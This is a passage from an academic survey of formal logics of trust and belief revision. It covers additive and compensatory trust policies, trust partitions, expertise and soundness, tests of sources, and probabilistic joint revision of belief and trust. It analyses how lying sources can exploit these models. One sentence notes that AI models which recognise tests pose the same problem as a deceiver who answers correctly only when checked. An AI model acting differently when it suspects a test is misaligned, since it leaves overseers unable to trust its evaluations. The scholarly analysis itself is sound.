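| Compensatory | s "closed", then t "open" | closed, strength 3 | closed, strength 2 |
| Compensatory | t "open", then s "closed" | open, strength 1 | undecided |

The order changes the outcome under both policies. Under the additive policy, it decides which source h believes. Lorini and colleagues prove that this holds generally for claims about basic facts. If h trusts the last source on what it says, h ends up believing it, whatever the earlier sources said. Even slight trust can overturn a strong belief. Suppose h believes with the maximum strength of 5 that the bridge is open, but still considers it possible that it is closed. One report of "closed" from t makes h believe, with strength 1, that it is closed. This is a serious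 defect if sources may lie, because a liar whom h barely trusts can override an honest expert by speaking last.

The compensatory policy prevents t from winning in this way. Lorini and colleagues introduce it to balance conflicting reports by how far h trusts each source, but the last row of the table shows that it does not quite succeed. After t has said "open", c has degree 1. s's report should then count for three degrees, but the first lowers c to 0 and the other two have no effect, because degrees cannot be negative and h's existing belief keeps o from rising. So t's one degree of trust cancels all three of s's. If h instead kept a running balance, adding 3 for s's "closed" and subtracting 1 for t's "open", the result would be 2 in favour of "closed" in either order, provided the total stayed within the scale.

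The additive policy keeps a version of BIT's central axiom for basic facts, since h believes whatever a trusted source has just said, but the compensatory policy gives the axiom up. There, after hearing s and then t, h trusts t on "open" and knows that t said the bridge is open, but believes that it is closed. BIT ruled this out, but it seems right to allow it, since with degrees, trusting a source can mean giving its word some weight without always accepting it.

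### Repetition and agreement

If s and t both say that the bridge is closed, each policy gives h a belief of strength 4. In the original example, Bill gets the same result when two stockbrokers, Mary and Jack, both tell him that a stock will go up. The order in which the sources speak doesn't matter here. Lorini and colleagues prove that, under the additive policy, it never matters when sources make the same claim about a basic fact.

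Adding the degrees makes sense if Mary and Jack have each studied the company. But if Jack just asked Mary, there is only one piece of evidence, and Bill should be no more confident than he was after hearing it from her. The logic cannot represent this difference because it records how much Bill trusts each broker but not where their opinions came from. The same problem would arise with two copies of one AI model.

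A single source can exploit the addition by repeating itself. Under the additive policy, if t says "open" three times to an undecided h, h believes it with strength 3, as if s had said it once. The compensatory policy only slows this down. After s has said "closed", o has degree 3, and this degree falls by one each time t says "open". After the third time h is undecided, and after the fourth h believes, with strength 1, that the bridge is open.

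Rodenhäuser's rules exclude this by definition. One condition on a dynamic attitude is that hearing the same proposition twice in a row from the same source has the same effect as hearing it once. The condition applies to propositions, so repeating a sentence can still have a new effect. Suppose that an infallibly trusted s says "the bridge is closed and you don't know it". h deletes the worlds where the bridge is open and so comes to know that it is closed, which makes the sentence false. If s says it again, h is left with no worlds. This doesn't violate the condition, because the sentence expresses a different proposition now that h's knowledge has changed.

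However, these rules also give no extra weight to agreement between independent sources. If two sources whom h minimally trusts have each been to the river and both say the bridge is closed, h is no more confident than after hearing one of them. When several fully trusted sources agree, only the most trusted one counts. So Rodenhäuser's rules give the right result if Jack copied Mary, but the additive policy gives a better one if he did not. To get both cases right, h would need to keep track of who has already spoken and how each source got its information.

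### Grading intelligence reports

The degrees in the logic of Lorini and colleagues go no lower than indifference, so a source can never make h less inclined to believe what it says. Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, combines degrees with distrust. The logic formalises a scale on which intelligence officers grade a message's credibility from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (improbable) and its source's reliability from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with 6 and F for "cannot be judged". Credibility gives the initial ranking of worlds, and reliability adjusts it. Ratings A, B and C move the worlds where the message is true up by three, two and one ranks, and the others down by as many. D and E do the reverse, by one rank and two, and F changes nothing. For example, a "probably true" message, graded 2, drops to 3 if its source is rated D and to 4 if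 its source is rated E. If the message's credibility cannot be judged, the source's rating alone decides its grade. Military doctrine requires officers to assess the two dimensions independently, but Icard cites a 1968 analysis by Baker, McKendry and Mace, who found that 87% of 695 ratings paired corresponding grades (A1, B2 and so on to F6). Icard takes such findings as a reason to let reliability merely adjust credibility. They also suggest a risk of double counting, because an officer who grades a message as credible partly because of its source will then raise it again for the same reason. Treating E as distrust is also questionable, since a source with a poor record may be wrong no more often than chance, and its reports would then be no evidence for the opposite.

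### Trust that reports cannot change

When a trusted source contradicts one of h's beliefs, BIT leaves open whether h gives up the belief or the trust. In these later systems, h never gives up the trust. Lorini and colleagues prove that, for basic facts, a report does not change how much h trusts any source. Suppose s says the bridge is closed, and h then walks to the river and finds the bridge open. h's trust in s about the bridge remains at 3, so h will give s's next report on it as much weight as the false one.

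Rodenhäuser makes the same assumption when he extends his system to several people who may be uncertain how much the others trust each source. He calls the assumption unrealistic and leaves the question of how trust changes to future work. Models in which trust changes with experience have since become a separate research topic.

In this larger system, someone else's trust can also affect h. Suppose that h strongly trusts s, that t trusts s infallibly, and that everyone knows this. When s says that the bridge is closed, the worlds where it is open disappear for h as well as for t, although h's strong trust alone would only rank them lower. Rodenhäuser explains that h can rely on t's having evidence that s is infallible, even if h has none. The worlds disappear because a report cannot occur in a world that some hearer's rule would delete, so as long as t trusts s infallibly, the model contains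 no situation in which s says "closed" and the bridge is open. If t is in fact merely gullible, s can lie to both of them, but the model excludes this case, which h needs to consider.

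## Believing a source only within its expertise

A single report can combine claims within the source's expertise with claims outside it. Suppose a doctor diagnoses a patient's breathing trouble as a viral infection and adds that the jewel in the patient's necklace is not a diamond. The patient should presumably believe the diagnosis and ignore the remark about the jewel. Hunter (2014) uses this example in *Belief Revision and Trust* to introduce a method that Booth and Hunter (2018) develop in *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision* and call trust-sensitive revision. The hearer h first weakens the report to the part on which h trusts the source s, and then revises h's beliefs with that part.

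Liau's logic BIT also lets h accept one half of a conjunction, but only if the modeller has put that half on h's list of trusted propositions. In trust-sensitive revision, the list follows from h's view of which situations s can tell apart.

### Grouping the worlds a source cannot tell apart

A trust partition divides the possible worlds into groups, so that every world belongs to exactly one. Two worlds share a group if h does not trust s to tell them apart. The patient has four worlds to consider:

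| World | Health | Jewel | Initial ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HD | healthy | diamond | most plausible |
| SD | sick | diamond | tied second |
| HF | healthy | fake | tied second |
| SF | sick | fake | least plausible |

The patient starts out believing that they are healthy and that the jewel is a diamond. They trust the doctor to tell sick from healthy but not diamond from fake, so the doctor's groups are {SD, SF} and {HD, HF}. A jeweller's groups would be {SD, HD} and {SF, HF}.

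When a report arrives, h takes three steps:

1. Find the worlds in which the report is true.
2. Add every world that shares a group with one of them.
3. Believe whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds of this larger set.

| The doctor says | Worlds where this is true | After step 2 | Most plausible | The patient now believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are sick." | SD, SF | SD, SF | SD | sick, diamond |
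| "The jewel is a fake." | HF, SF | all four | HD | healthy, diamond |
| "You are sick and the jewel is a fake." | SF | SD, SF | SD | sick, diamond |

The patient accepts the doctor's diagnosis but ignores a separate remark about the jewel. If the doctor reports both together, the patient accepts only the diagnosis.

If all the worlds form one group, nothing s says can change h's beliefs. If every world has a group to itself, h revises by the whole report, as in the classical theory. Between these extremes, smaller groups mean broader trust. In *Trust-Sensitive Belief Revision* (2015), the first joint version of the theory, Hunter and Booth state that whatever h would believe after a report from one source, h would also believe after the same report from a more broadly trusted source. The doctor example contradicts this, because a patient who believes they are healthy keeps that belief when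 a complete stranger says "you are sick" but loses it when the doctor says the same. The 2018 paper does not include the claim among its results.

### Where the list of trusted propositions comes from

In Booth and Hunter's system, h trusts s on φ if the worlds where φ is true make up one or more whole groups. Take the three worlds used earlier to illustrate neighbourhood semantics. The bridge is open in a, the bridge is closed but the ferry is running in b, and there is no way across in c. If h trusts a bridge keeper only to recognise whether the bridge is open, the groups are {a} and {b, c}. So h trusts the keeper on "the bridge is open" but not on "there is some way across", which is true in a and b and so includes only part of the group {b, c}. The partition therefore explains why trust need not carry over to consequences, a result Liau wanted.

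However, a partition always makes trust symmetric. If the φ-worlds are made up of whole groups, then the ¬φ-worlds are too, so h trusts s on φ exactly when h trusts s on ¬φ. Booth and Hunter point out that this is Liau's optional axiom of symmetric trust. Here, as in BIT, the axiom is a poor fit for sources that may lie.

Trust can be asymmetric even when the source is honest. In Hunter and Booth's *Joint Trust for Belief Revision* (2023), a zookeeper watches a sick animal on only the second of two days. The manager should believe this keeper's report that the animal has eaten, but not a report that it hasn't, since it might have eaten on the first day. To allow this asymmetry, Hunter and Booth replace the partition with a list of trusted sentences for each source, and h accepts the strongest sentence on the list that follows from the report. The choice of sentences on the list again has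 to be explained outside the model.

The manager should also believe that the animal has not eaten if both keepers, who between them watched for two days, say so together. This does not follow in the 2023 system, because h trusts a group only on sentences on which h trusts at least one member, and h does not trust either keeper on "the animal has not eaten".

### What replaces automatic acceptance

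Trust-sensitive revision violates Success, the AGM requirement that h always accept new information, since the patient does not come to believe that the jewel is a fake. It also violates a weaker version, which requires h to accept any report compatible with what h already believes. Booth and Hunter ask why h should accept an untrusted source's claim just because it is compatible with h's beliefs.

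A postulate called Proxy Success replaces it. Every report φ entails some claim ψ that h believes after revising by φ, and revising by ψ instead would have had exactly the same effect on h. When the doctor says "you are sick and the jewel is a fake", ψ can be "you are sick". When the doctor mentions only the jewel, ψ can be a logical truth, which changes nothing.

Booth and Hunter also show, with a puzzle about a lamp, that h might believe s if s answered "no" to a question but not if s answered "yes". The lamp takes two batteries. It is bright if both work, dim if one works and off if neither does. You supply one battery and an adversary supplies the other, then tests the lamp in private. You trust the adversary to tell bright, dim and off apart. The world where only your battery works is therefore in the same group as the world where only the adversary's works. You believe that your own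 battery works and have no opinion about the other.

| The adversary says | Most plausible worlds after weakening | What you believe about the adversary's battery |
|---|---|---|
| "My battery is dead." | only yours works | it is dead |
| "My battery works." | both work; only yours works | no opinion |
| "Both batteries work." | both work | it works |

It makes sense to treat "dead" and "works" differently. An adversary who expected their own battery to work could see a dim light and sincerely conclude that yours had failed. But they would report their own battery dead only after seeing no light at all.

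Booth and Hunter's representation theorem shows that a method of revision meets nine conditions if and only if some AGM method, together with a partition for each possible set of starting beliefs, produces the same results. One condition is Proxy Success. Others require that a consistent report leaves h with consistent beliefs, that equivalent reports have the same effect, and that after hearing "φ or ψ", h believes what h would have believed after φ, what h would have believed after ψ, or only what h would have believed in both cases.

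The proof also shows how to recover the partition from h's behaviour. Two worlds share a group exactly when a full description of either one would lead h to the same beliefs. So someone who knew how h would react to each such description could work out what h trusts s to distinguish, even if h had never said so, and a source could use that knowledge to mislead h.

### How a source can exploit the partition

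Suppose s wants h to believe φ. Booth and Hunter call a method *manipulable* if saying φ can fail to convince h when saying something else would succeed. They prove that trust-sensitive revision is manipulable, and the lamp is an example. If the light was dim because the adversary's battery is dead, the adversary cannot convince you that it works by saying "my battery works". The lie "both batteries work" does convince you, because recognising a bright light is the one thing you trust the adversary to do.

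Manipulation in this sense does not always require a lie. If the light was bright, "both batteries work" is true, and the adversary can manipulate the hearer just by being more specific. Booth and Hunter consider manipulability neither surprising nor undesirable, since trusting someone to draw a distinction means accepting what follows from it. This is a good defence if the light was bright, but it does not help the hearer if the light was dim and the adversary lied about it.

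A source can use a lie within its expertise to change h's mind about something outside that expertise. Suppose s is the bridge keeper, whom h trusts about the bridge but not about the ferry. h believes that the bridge is open and the ferry is idle, but would expect the ferry to be running if the bridge were closed. So h's ranking puts "open, idle" first and "closed, running" second, with the other two combinations tied below. The bridge is in fact open, but s wants h to walk down to the ferry.

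- If s says "the ferry is running", the report is true in one open world and one closed world. After weakening, h is left with all four worlds, and nothing changes.
- If s says "the bridge is closed", only the two closed worlds remain. The ferry is running in the more plausible of them, so h now believes that it is running.

The keeper has to know h's ranking as well as the partition, but need not have any authority on ferries.

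Being vague does not help s. Booth and Hunter prove that if h would not believe φ on hearing φ, h would not believe it on hearing "φ or ψ" either. They also show that manipulation is impossible when h trusts s to distinguish either no worlds or all of them. In the second case, s can still lie to h and does not need an indirect approach, because h will believe any consistent falsehood that s states outright. Manipulability therefore concerns whether s can gain by saying something other than what s wants h to believe, not whether s can deceive h.

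Coarse groups limit the harm a lying source can do. With the ranking in the medical example, any consistent statement from the doctor leaves the patient believing either "sick, diamond" or "healthy, diamond". A lying doctor can therefore frighten or falsely reassure the patient, but cannot change their belief that the jewel is a diamond.

### When two trusted sources disagree

h can combine simultaneous reports by weakening each one and keeping the worlds that fit them all. If the doctor says "sick" and the jeweller says "fake", the patient believes both. If they swap subjects, the patient ignores both. But if h trusts two sources on the same question and they contradict each other, no worlds are left.

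Hunter deals with this by replacing each partition with distances between worlds. The greater the distance between two worlds, the more h trusts the source to tell them apart. Suppose a general practitioner says that a patient has skin cancer and a specialist says that the patient does not. The patient may also have an ear infection, which any doctor can diagnose. For the general practitioner, two worlds that differ only over skin cancer are at distance 1, and any other two worlds are at distance 2. For the specialist, any two worlds are at distance 2. For each source, the patient merges worlds whose distance is no greater than a threshold, which starts at 0 and rises until some world fits both reports. At 0 the reports conflict. At 1 the general practitioner's report no longer excludes any world, so the patient believes the specialist.

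The more trusted source prevails regardless of who speaks last, unlike in Rodenhäuser's system. Booth and Hunter require the distance from x to z to be no greater than the larger of the distances from x to y and from y to z, a condition that Hunter's original version lacks. Without it, x could be at distance 1 from y, and y at distance 1 from z, but x at distance 2 from z. Merging at threshold 1 would then not produce separate groups.

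Another problem is that the threshold applies to every subject at once. Suppose two equally trusted specialists agree that a patient has an ear infection but disagree about whether the patient has cancer. Their reports become compatible only at threshold 2, where all the worlds merge, so the patient does not even learn about the ear infection.

### Expertise and soundness

A trust partition records h's opinion of s, which can be wrong. Singleton (2021), in *A Logic of Expertise*, uses the same structure to describe what a source can in fact distinguish. The two main definitions, in terms of groups, are these:

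- A source is an **expert on φ** if none of its groups contains both a world where φ is true and a world where φ is false.
- A claim φ is **sound** for a source if the actual world shares a group with at least one world where φ is true.

Singleton proves that expertise and soundness can both be expressed in terms of knowledge. An expert on φ would know φ in every possible world where φ is true, and would know ¬φ in every world where φ is false. This is a stronger condition than Demolombe's competence, which a source can have on a subject just by never forming an opinion about it. A claim is sound for a source if the source does not know that the claim is false.

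Singleton's example is an economist who says that widespread vaccination will help the economy recover but that the vaccine causes health problems. The economist is an expert on the recovery but not on health. In fact the economy will recover and the vaccine is harmless, so the report is false. But it is sound, because the economist cannot tell the actual world from one where both claims are true. h can therefore extract a true conclusion from a false report:

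1. The report is sound.
2. "The economy will recover" follows from the report, and the economist is an expert on it.
3. If a claim is sound for a source, every consequence on which the source is an expert is true.
4. So the economy will recover.

In the third step, if the consequence were false, the economist would know this and so would know that the whole report was false.

Assuming that a report is sound is weaker than assuming that the source is sincere. A source can soundly assert φ when it has no idea whether φ is true, or even when it believes φ is false, provided it does not know that φ is false. Assuming soundness therefore permits some bluffs and some lies, but excludes every report that the source knows to be false.

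In *Expertise and information*, Singleton and Booth (2023) also consider a one-sided kind of expertise, the ability to refute φ whenever φ is false. Under this definition, a source can be an expert on φ without being an expert on ¬φ.

### Two doctors with unknown expertise

So far h has known in advance which distinctions to trust s to make. In *Who's the Expert?*, Singleton and Booth (2022) drop that assumption. Their hearer receives reports about several cases, such as patients, from sources of unknown expertise, along with some information that is certainly correct. Each source's expertise is the same in every case. Singleton and Booth assume that all reports are sound, which they describe as assuming that sources are honest and that experts are always right.

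In their hospital example, a reliable blood test shows that patient 1 has condition X. Dr A says that patient 2 has it too, but Dr B disagrees. It then emerges that Dr A had earlier said that patient 1 did not have X. h can reason as follows:

1. The doctors contradict each other about patient 2, so they cannot both be experts on X.
2. Dr A was wrong about patient 1, so Dr A is not an expert on X.
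3. At least one of the doctors is presumably an expert on X, so it must be Dr B.
4. So patient 2 does not have X.

The first two steps follow from the soundness of the reports, and Singleton and Booth count their conclusions as knowledge. The third step is an optimistic guess that h may have to give up, so h only believes the last two conclusions. A report about one patient settles a dispute about another by changing h's view of the doctors. The order in which h hears the reports makes no difference.

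One way to be optimistic is to rank the worlds in advance, treating those where sources have more expertise as more plausible, and believe what is true in the most plausible worlds that fit the reports. This can be too cautious. Suppose there is no blood test, Dr A says that patient 1 has X, Dr B says that patient 1 does not, and Dr A then says that patient 2 has X. Nobody has contradicted the last report, but h does not believe it, because a ranking that treats the doctors alike cannot favour the worlds where Dr A is the expert. Singleton and Booth prove a general version of this result. If h starts with no prior knowledge, no fixed ranking that treats sources alike and favours expertise can satisfy their basic conditions and also let h accept every new report that h has no reason to reject.

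Their alternative gives each world a penalty for every report, depending on how far the source lacks expertise on it. X is the only condition in question in this example, so the penalty is 0 if the reporting doctor is an expert on X and 1 otherwise. Worlds where Dr A is the expert get a total of 1, for Dr B's single report, while worlds where Dr B is the expert get 2, for Dr A's two reports. So h believes Dr A about both patients.

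Accepting the report about patient 2 seems reasonable, but h has also sided with Dr A on patient 1 only because Dr A said more. The method counts repeated reports separately, so Dr A could have won the original disagreement just by saying the same thing twice. This benefits a persistent liar, as does Lorini and colleagues' additive policy.

### When non-experts lead to the truth

Singleton and Booth (2024) ask in *Truth-tracking with Non-expert Information Sources* when a hearer can be sure of eventually reaching the truth. In their example, a doctor can tell whether a patient has at least one of two conditions, X and Y, but not which. A technician can test for X but not Y. Each reports everything they consider possible.

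| The patient actually has | The doctor considers possible | The technician considers possible | What h can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| only Y | both, only X, only Y | only Y, neither | only Y |
| both | both, only X, only Y | both, only X | X, and perhaps Y |

In the first row, h combines "the patient has X or Y" from the doctor with "the patient does not have X" from the technician to reach a complete diagnosis that neither source could make alone. In general, h can settle whether φ is true in a given case exactly when there are true claims, each within the expertise of at least one source, that together imply φ or ¬φ.

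The two patients also show h the limits of each source's expertise. For instance, the technician's reports show that the test cannot distinguish "only Y" from "neither", or "both" from "only X". The limits of a narrow expertise are easier to learn, because each case reveals a large group of conditions that the source cannot tell apart. If a source could distinguish all four conditions, h would need to see at least three patients in different conditions to learn this.

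To be sure of getting as close to the truth as the reports allow, h must credit sources with expertise wherever the reports could be complete and still allow for it. Singleton and Booth prove this for methods that meet some mild conditions. For example, if a source has called φ possible but has not called ¬φ possible, h should assume that the source can rule out ¬φ. If this is wrong, the source will eventually report that ¬φ is possible, and h can drop the assumption.

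But h must look for the right kind of expertise. A method that only counts expertise on the basic sentences "the patient has X" and "the patient has Y" can fail, because the doctor is an expert on neither. It doesn't count the doctor's ability to tell that a patient has at least one of the conditions. A method that maximises the number of groups avoids this problem.

These results depend on sources eventually reporting every possibility they cannot exclude, even when the possibilities contradict each other. Singleton and Booth acknowledge that this is a very strong assumption, since real sources may prefer to report only what they believe.

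### An expert who lies

All these methods can protect h from a source, sincere or not, that speaks outside its expertise, but not from one that knows the truth and denies it. If the bridge keeper s can see that the bridge is open and says "closed", the weakening step leaves the report unchanged, because h trusts s to tell open from closed. A source that h trusts to make more distinctions can choose h's false beliefs more precisely.

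The hospital example goes wrong in the same way. Suppose that patient 2 does have X, that Dr B knows this but lies, and that Dr A is a poor diagnostician who guessed right. h receives the same four reports as before and again believes Dr B. If a later blood test exposes the falsehood, h must conclude, because soundness is assumed, that Dr B is not an expert on X, and this false conclusion counts as knowledge. h will stop relying on Dr B about X, which is some protection, but may go on trusting Dr B about condition Y, because the method treats a lie as a gap in expertise, and a doctor who knows little about X might be excellent on Y. In Amgoud and Demolombe's system, by contrast, evidence of one lie can count against a source's sincerity on other subjects.

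A liar can also exploit the truth-tracking results' requirement that h be generous in crediting sources with expertise. If s keeps saying that the bridge is closed and never admits that it might be open, h should credit s with the ability to tell. An honest source without that ability would eventually admit that both are possible, but a liar never has to, so h may never be corrected.

Hunter recognises that dishonesty needs different treatment. If h does not trust s to be honest, h has little reason to believe any part of a message that comes directly from s. Weakening a doctor's message "you are sick and the jewel is a fake" to "you are sick" makes sense if the doctor knows nothing about jewels, but not if the doctor may be lying about everything.

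In Booth and Hunter's system, h could guard against a suspected liar by pretending that s cannot distinguish an open bridge from a closed one. If h puts the open-bridge and closed-bridge worlds in the same group, h ignores s's claim that the bridge is closed. But since trust is symmetric, h also ignores s's claim that the bridge is open, even though s has no motive to make that claim falsely. With the list of trusted sentences in Hunter and Booth's 2023 system, h can accept one report and reject the other, provided h already knows which report is likely to be a lie.

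## Learning whom to trust from tests and past reports

A hearer h who does not know whether to trust a source s can test s with a question whose answer h already knows. For example, the investor who needs the interest rate can first ask each of the three web services for the exchange rate. In Liau's logic BIT, a wrong answer shows that h does not trust the service on that rate, but nothing follows from a correct answer. Dastani and colleagues extend BIT so that h can also gain trust in a service from a correct answer.

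### Asking about something the hearer knows

Q_hs φ means that h has asked s a question to which φ is a possible answer. The new axiom is:

(Q_hs φ ∧ B_h φ ∧ B_h I_hs φ) → T_hs φ

If h asked the question, already believes φ, and believes that s answered φ, then h trusts s on φ.

Trust on φ alone is no use to h, who believes φ anyway. Dastani and colleagues therefore add topics. A topic is a set of basic sentences, and "financial information" contains every possible exchange rate and interest rate. If every topic of φ is also a topic of ψ, and φ has at least one, then h's trust in s on φ extends to ψ. Suppose h believes that a euro is worth 1.00 dollars:

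1. h asks s for the exchange rate.
2. s answers "1.00", so h trusts s on that rate.
3. Exchange rates and interest rates share their only topic, so h trusts s on every interest rate too.
4. s says that the interest rate is 5%. By the central axiom, h believes it.

One correct answer is therefore enough for h to trust a service on the whole topic, which is far too weak a test. Suppose two services both give the correct exchange rate, but one says that the interest rate is 4% and the other says 5%. Then h would have to believe both, which axiom D does not allow. So the logic has no model in which two services pass the test and then disagree, or in which one service passes and then gives an interest rate that h does not believe.

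The axiom also does not account for how hard the question was. A source that guesses will get half the yes-or-no questions right, but will rarely get an exchange rate right. Dastani and colleagues acknowledge that the axiom does not suit every setting. A teacher who knows all the answers to an exam will not trust a student on the remaining questions just because the first answer was correct.

### A source that recognises the test

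Dastani and colleagues assume that the web service has nothing to gain by seeming trustworthy when it is not. If that assumption is false, the test can do harm. Suppose the interest rate is 4%, but the owner of s makes money when investors think it is higher.

1. h asks for the exchange rate. Anyone can look this up, so s suspects a test and answers correctly.
2. h now trusts s on all financial information.
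3. h asks for the interest rate, and s says 5%.
4. h believes it.

If h had skipped the test, h would have had no trust in s and would have kept an open mind.

Such a test achieves little. Suppose h thinks there is an 80% chance that s is honest, a 10% chance that s always lies, and a 10% chance that s lies exactly when h cannot check. A correct answer rules out the constant liar, which raises the probability that s is honest to 89% and the probability that s lies exactly when h cannot check to 11%. More questions of the same kind will not change these probabilities.

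The test works better if s does not realise that h knows the answer. One could add this to the axiom as the condition B_h ¬B_s B_h φ, meaning that h believes that s does not believe that h believes φ. For example, an investor who has just heard the central bank's announcement could ask s for the interest rate. A deceiver who took this for a real question would lie and give itself away. But a patient deceiver can treat every question as a possible test and lie only when the stakes are high. AI models that recognise tests raise the same difficulty.

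A source's own reports may also lead h to trust it. Li, van der Torre and Yu (2026), in *A Logical Analysis of an Information Filtering Architecture*, separate two steps. First, h works out which claims to trust from everything h has been told. Then h accepts whatever follows from claims that are both reported and trusted. Trust can be conditional. In their example, h trusts an epidemiologist on vaccination unconditionally, but on the economic effects of lockdowns only given the information that the epidemiologist has also published in economics journals.

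The condition is met once someone reports the publications, even if h does not believe the report. So an epidemiologist who says "I have published in economics journals, and lockdowns do not prevent recessions" gets h to accept the second claim even if h doubts the first. To prevent this, h would have to believe the report before relying on it.

Li and colleagues also ask which claims a source can get h to accept by choosing what to report. Extending h's trust from two claims to their conjunction adds nothing to these, because h could already accept both claims and combine them. Symmetric trust does add to them, because if h trusts s on φ, s can also convince h of ¬φ.

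### Learning from a record

h can learn from a longer record which subjects s is good at. *Trust Graphs for Belief Revision* (Hunter and Tadey, 2022) gives every pair of possible worlds a weight, which is higher the more h trusts s to tell the two worlds apart. All pairs start with the same weight. When s reports φ, h adds 1 to the weight of each pair of worlds that differ on φ if the report is true, and subtracts 1 if it is false.

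In their example, s reports on the lights in two rooms, A and B. The record contains four reports: "A is on" twice (correct each time), "B is on" (false), and "both are on" (correct). The weights start at 4, the number of reports.

| Pair of worlds | Where they differ | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| both on; only A on | room B | 4 |
| only B on; both off | room B | 3 |
| both on; only B on | room A | 7 |
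| only A on; both off | room A | 6 |
| both on; both off | both rooms | 6 |
| only A on; only B on | both rooms | 5 |

If h merges worlds whose weight is 4 or less, two groups remain, one with the light on in room A and one with it off. These groups form a trust partition of the kind Booth and Hunter use, in which h trusts s about room A but not about room B. h gets this partition without anyone declaring in advance that the rooms are separate topics.

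Hunter and Tadey intend this to model only what s knows, not whether s is honest. If s lied about room B, h would wrongly conclude that s cannot tell whether the light there is on.

In *A Tool for Reasoning about Trust and Belief*, Hunter and Iglesias (2024) present software for handling reports from sources that may be dishonest. Each source has a trust score, which rises when h's own observation confirms one of the source's reports and falls when an observation contradicts one. The score can also change when the source agrees or disagrees with another source whose score is much higher. If the score drops below a threshold, h ignores the source. The user chooses all these amounts.

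Suppose s starts with a score of 5 and t with a score of 4, and each contradicted report lowers a source's score by 2. Source s says that it is raining and hot, while t says that it is not raining. Then h looks at a thermometer and finds that it is cold. The score of s drops to 3, and h now believes t about the rain. This would happen even if s had started with a score of 50, because the formal definition discards all of a source's reports from that round if one of them contradicts the observation. That is hard to reconcile with Hunter and Iglesias's own remark that a strongly trusted source is unlikely to be discounted after one false report.

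A deceiver can also exploit the scoring. If a confirmed report adds 1 point and a contradicted one subtracts 2, s can make up for a lie by later making two obviously true reports. Lies that h never checks may not lower the score of s at all.

### Lie or mistake

A single score combines dishonesty with error. In *Trusting the messenger because of the message*, Paglieri, Castelfranchi and colleagues (2014) argue that what h discovers about the quality of a report should affect h's view of its source, and that h should divide this effect intelligently between the source's sincerity and competence. They treat competence as relative to a subject.

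A simple calculation shows how such a division could work. Suppose that when s answers a yes-or-no question, there is a 10% chance that s is lying and, independently, a 30% chance that s is mistaken. The answer is false if exactly one of these happens:

- s is honest but mistaken: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.
- s is lying and not mistaken: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.

If h finds that the answer was false, the probability that s lied is 0.07/0.34, or about 21%. A mistake is more likely, but h should still be more suspicious of s's honesty than before. If h then learns that s was standing next to the bridge, so the chance of a mistake was only 1%, the probability of a lie rises to about 92%. How far h should suspect a lie rather than a mistake therefore depends on what h knows about s's opportunities to find out the truth.

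### Revising belief and trust together

In the previous examples, h could check what s said, but often h can only compare it with what other people say. A change in h's beliefs may then change h's trust, and vice versa. Yasser and Ismail, in *On the Joint Revision of Belief and Trust*, argue that revising beliefs and revising trust are inseparable.

Suppose s told h yesterday that the bridge is closed and that the inn is full. Today t, whom h trusts much more, says that the bridge is open, so h believes t and stops believing that the bridge is closed. This gives h a reason to trust s less, and h may also stop believing that the inn is full, even though t said nothing about the inn. Classical belief revision would count this as irrational, because it requires h to change beliefs as little as possible. If a third source, u, had said earlier that carts were crossing the bridge, t's report supports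 that claim, so h may trust u more and begin to believe other things that u said. These new beliefs can in turn change how much h trusts other sources.

Yasser and Ismail's model records how strongly h holds each belief, how much h trusts each source on each topic, and who said what. A topic can contain a sentence without containing its negation, so h can trust s more on "the bridge is open" than on "the bridge is closed".

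They propose eight conditions on how a report may change this record. Among other things:

- h's beliefs must be consistent afterwards.
- Hearing φ must never strengthen h's belief in ¬φ. This excludes distrust, which Yasser and Ismail leave aside.
- s can gain trust by reporting φ only if h ends up believing φ and already had evidence for φ that does not depend on s.

The last condition is meant to stop s from confirming its own claims. But h may forget where a belief came from, and a belief with no recorded source counts as independent. For example, s says that the bridge is closed, and h believes it but forgets who said it. If s then says it again, the condition allows h to trust s more.

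Three of the eight conditions restrict how trust may change, but none requires it to change. Yasser and Ismail defend this with an example that can be restated for the river. Suppose h believes that the river is high if it rained all night, and that it did not rain all night if the road is dry. Source s says that the river is high and the road is dry. Then t, whom h trusts more than s, says that it rained all night. Because h believes t, h gives up the belief that the road is dry, which counts against s. But the rain also confirms that the river is high, which counts in favour of s. Yasser and Ismail conclude that no general rule can settle whether h should trust s more or less.

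They also treat sincerity and competence as a single quality, reliability, so their model cannot distinguish lies from honest mistakes. The model uses only what h has heard about the world. It leaves out what h might hear about s's honesty from other people, who may be lying themselves.

### A calculation with probabilities

Probability theory does give a rule for changing belief and trust together. Suppose h thinks there is an 80% chance that s is truthful, and that otherwise s always lies. h asks s whether some claim is true. Before hearing the answer, h gives the claim a probability of 10%. There are four possibilities:

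| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| s is truthful | s says yes: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | s says no: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| s is a liar | s says no: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | s says yes: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |

If s says yes, only two cases remain. Either s is truthful and the claim is true, with probability 0.08, or s is lying and the claim is false, with probability 0.18. These add up to 0.26, so the claim's new probability is 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31, and so is the probability that s is truthful. The report therefore makes the claim about three times as likely as before, while h's trust in s falls from 0.8 to about 0.31.

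h's prior opinion of the claim determines what happens to h's trust. If h had given the claim a probability of 50%, trust would have stayed at 0.8, and at 90% it would have risen to 0.97. Two travellers who trust s equally can therefore hear the same sentence and disagree afterwards about whether s is a liar.

The calculation reproduces the chain reactions that Yasser and Ismail describe. Suppose s had earlier made an unrelated claim that h considered 50% likely, and that this report raised its probability to 0.8. When s makes the surprising claim, the probability of the earlier one also drops to 0.31. Suppose another source, t, then confirms the surprising claim, and h independently considers t 80% likely to be truthful and otherwise a constant liar. The probability of the surprising claim and the probability that s is truthful both rise to 0.64.

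### The 2026 result

In this calculation, h has precise views about how s behaves when it is not truthful. *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) shows that a hearer who doubts a source and meets certain rationality conditions must reason as if they had such views.

In their setting, h receives a signal and a description of its source, which gives the probability of each signal in each possible state of the world. A hearer who trusts the description completely satisfies *Homogeneity*, which means that h's beliefs after receiving the signal stay the same if the signal becomes rarer by the same factor in every state, because only the ratios between the probabilities matter.

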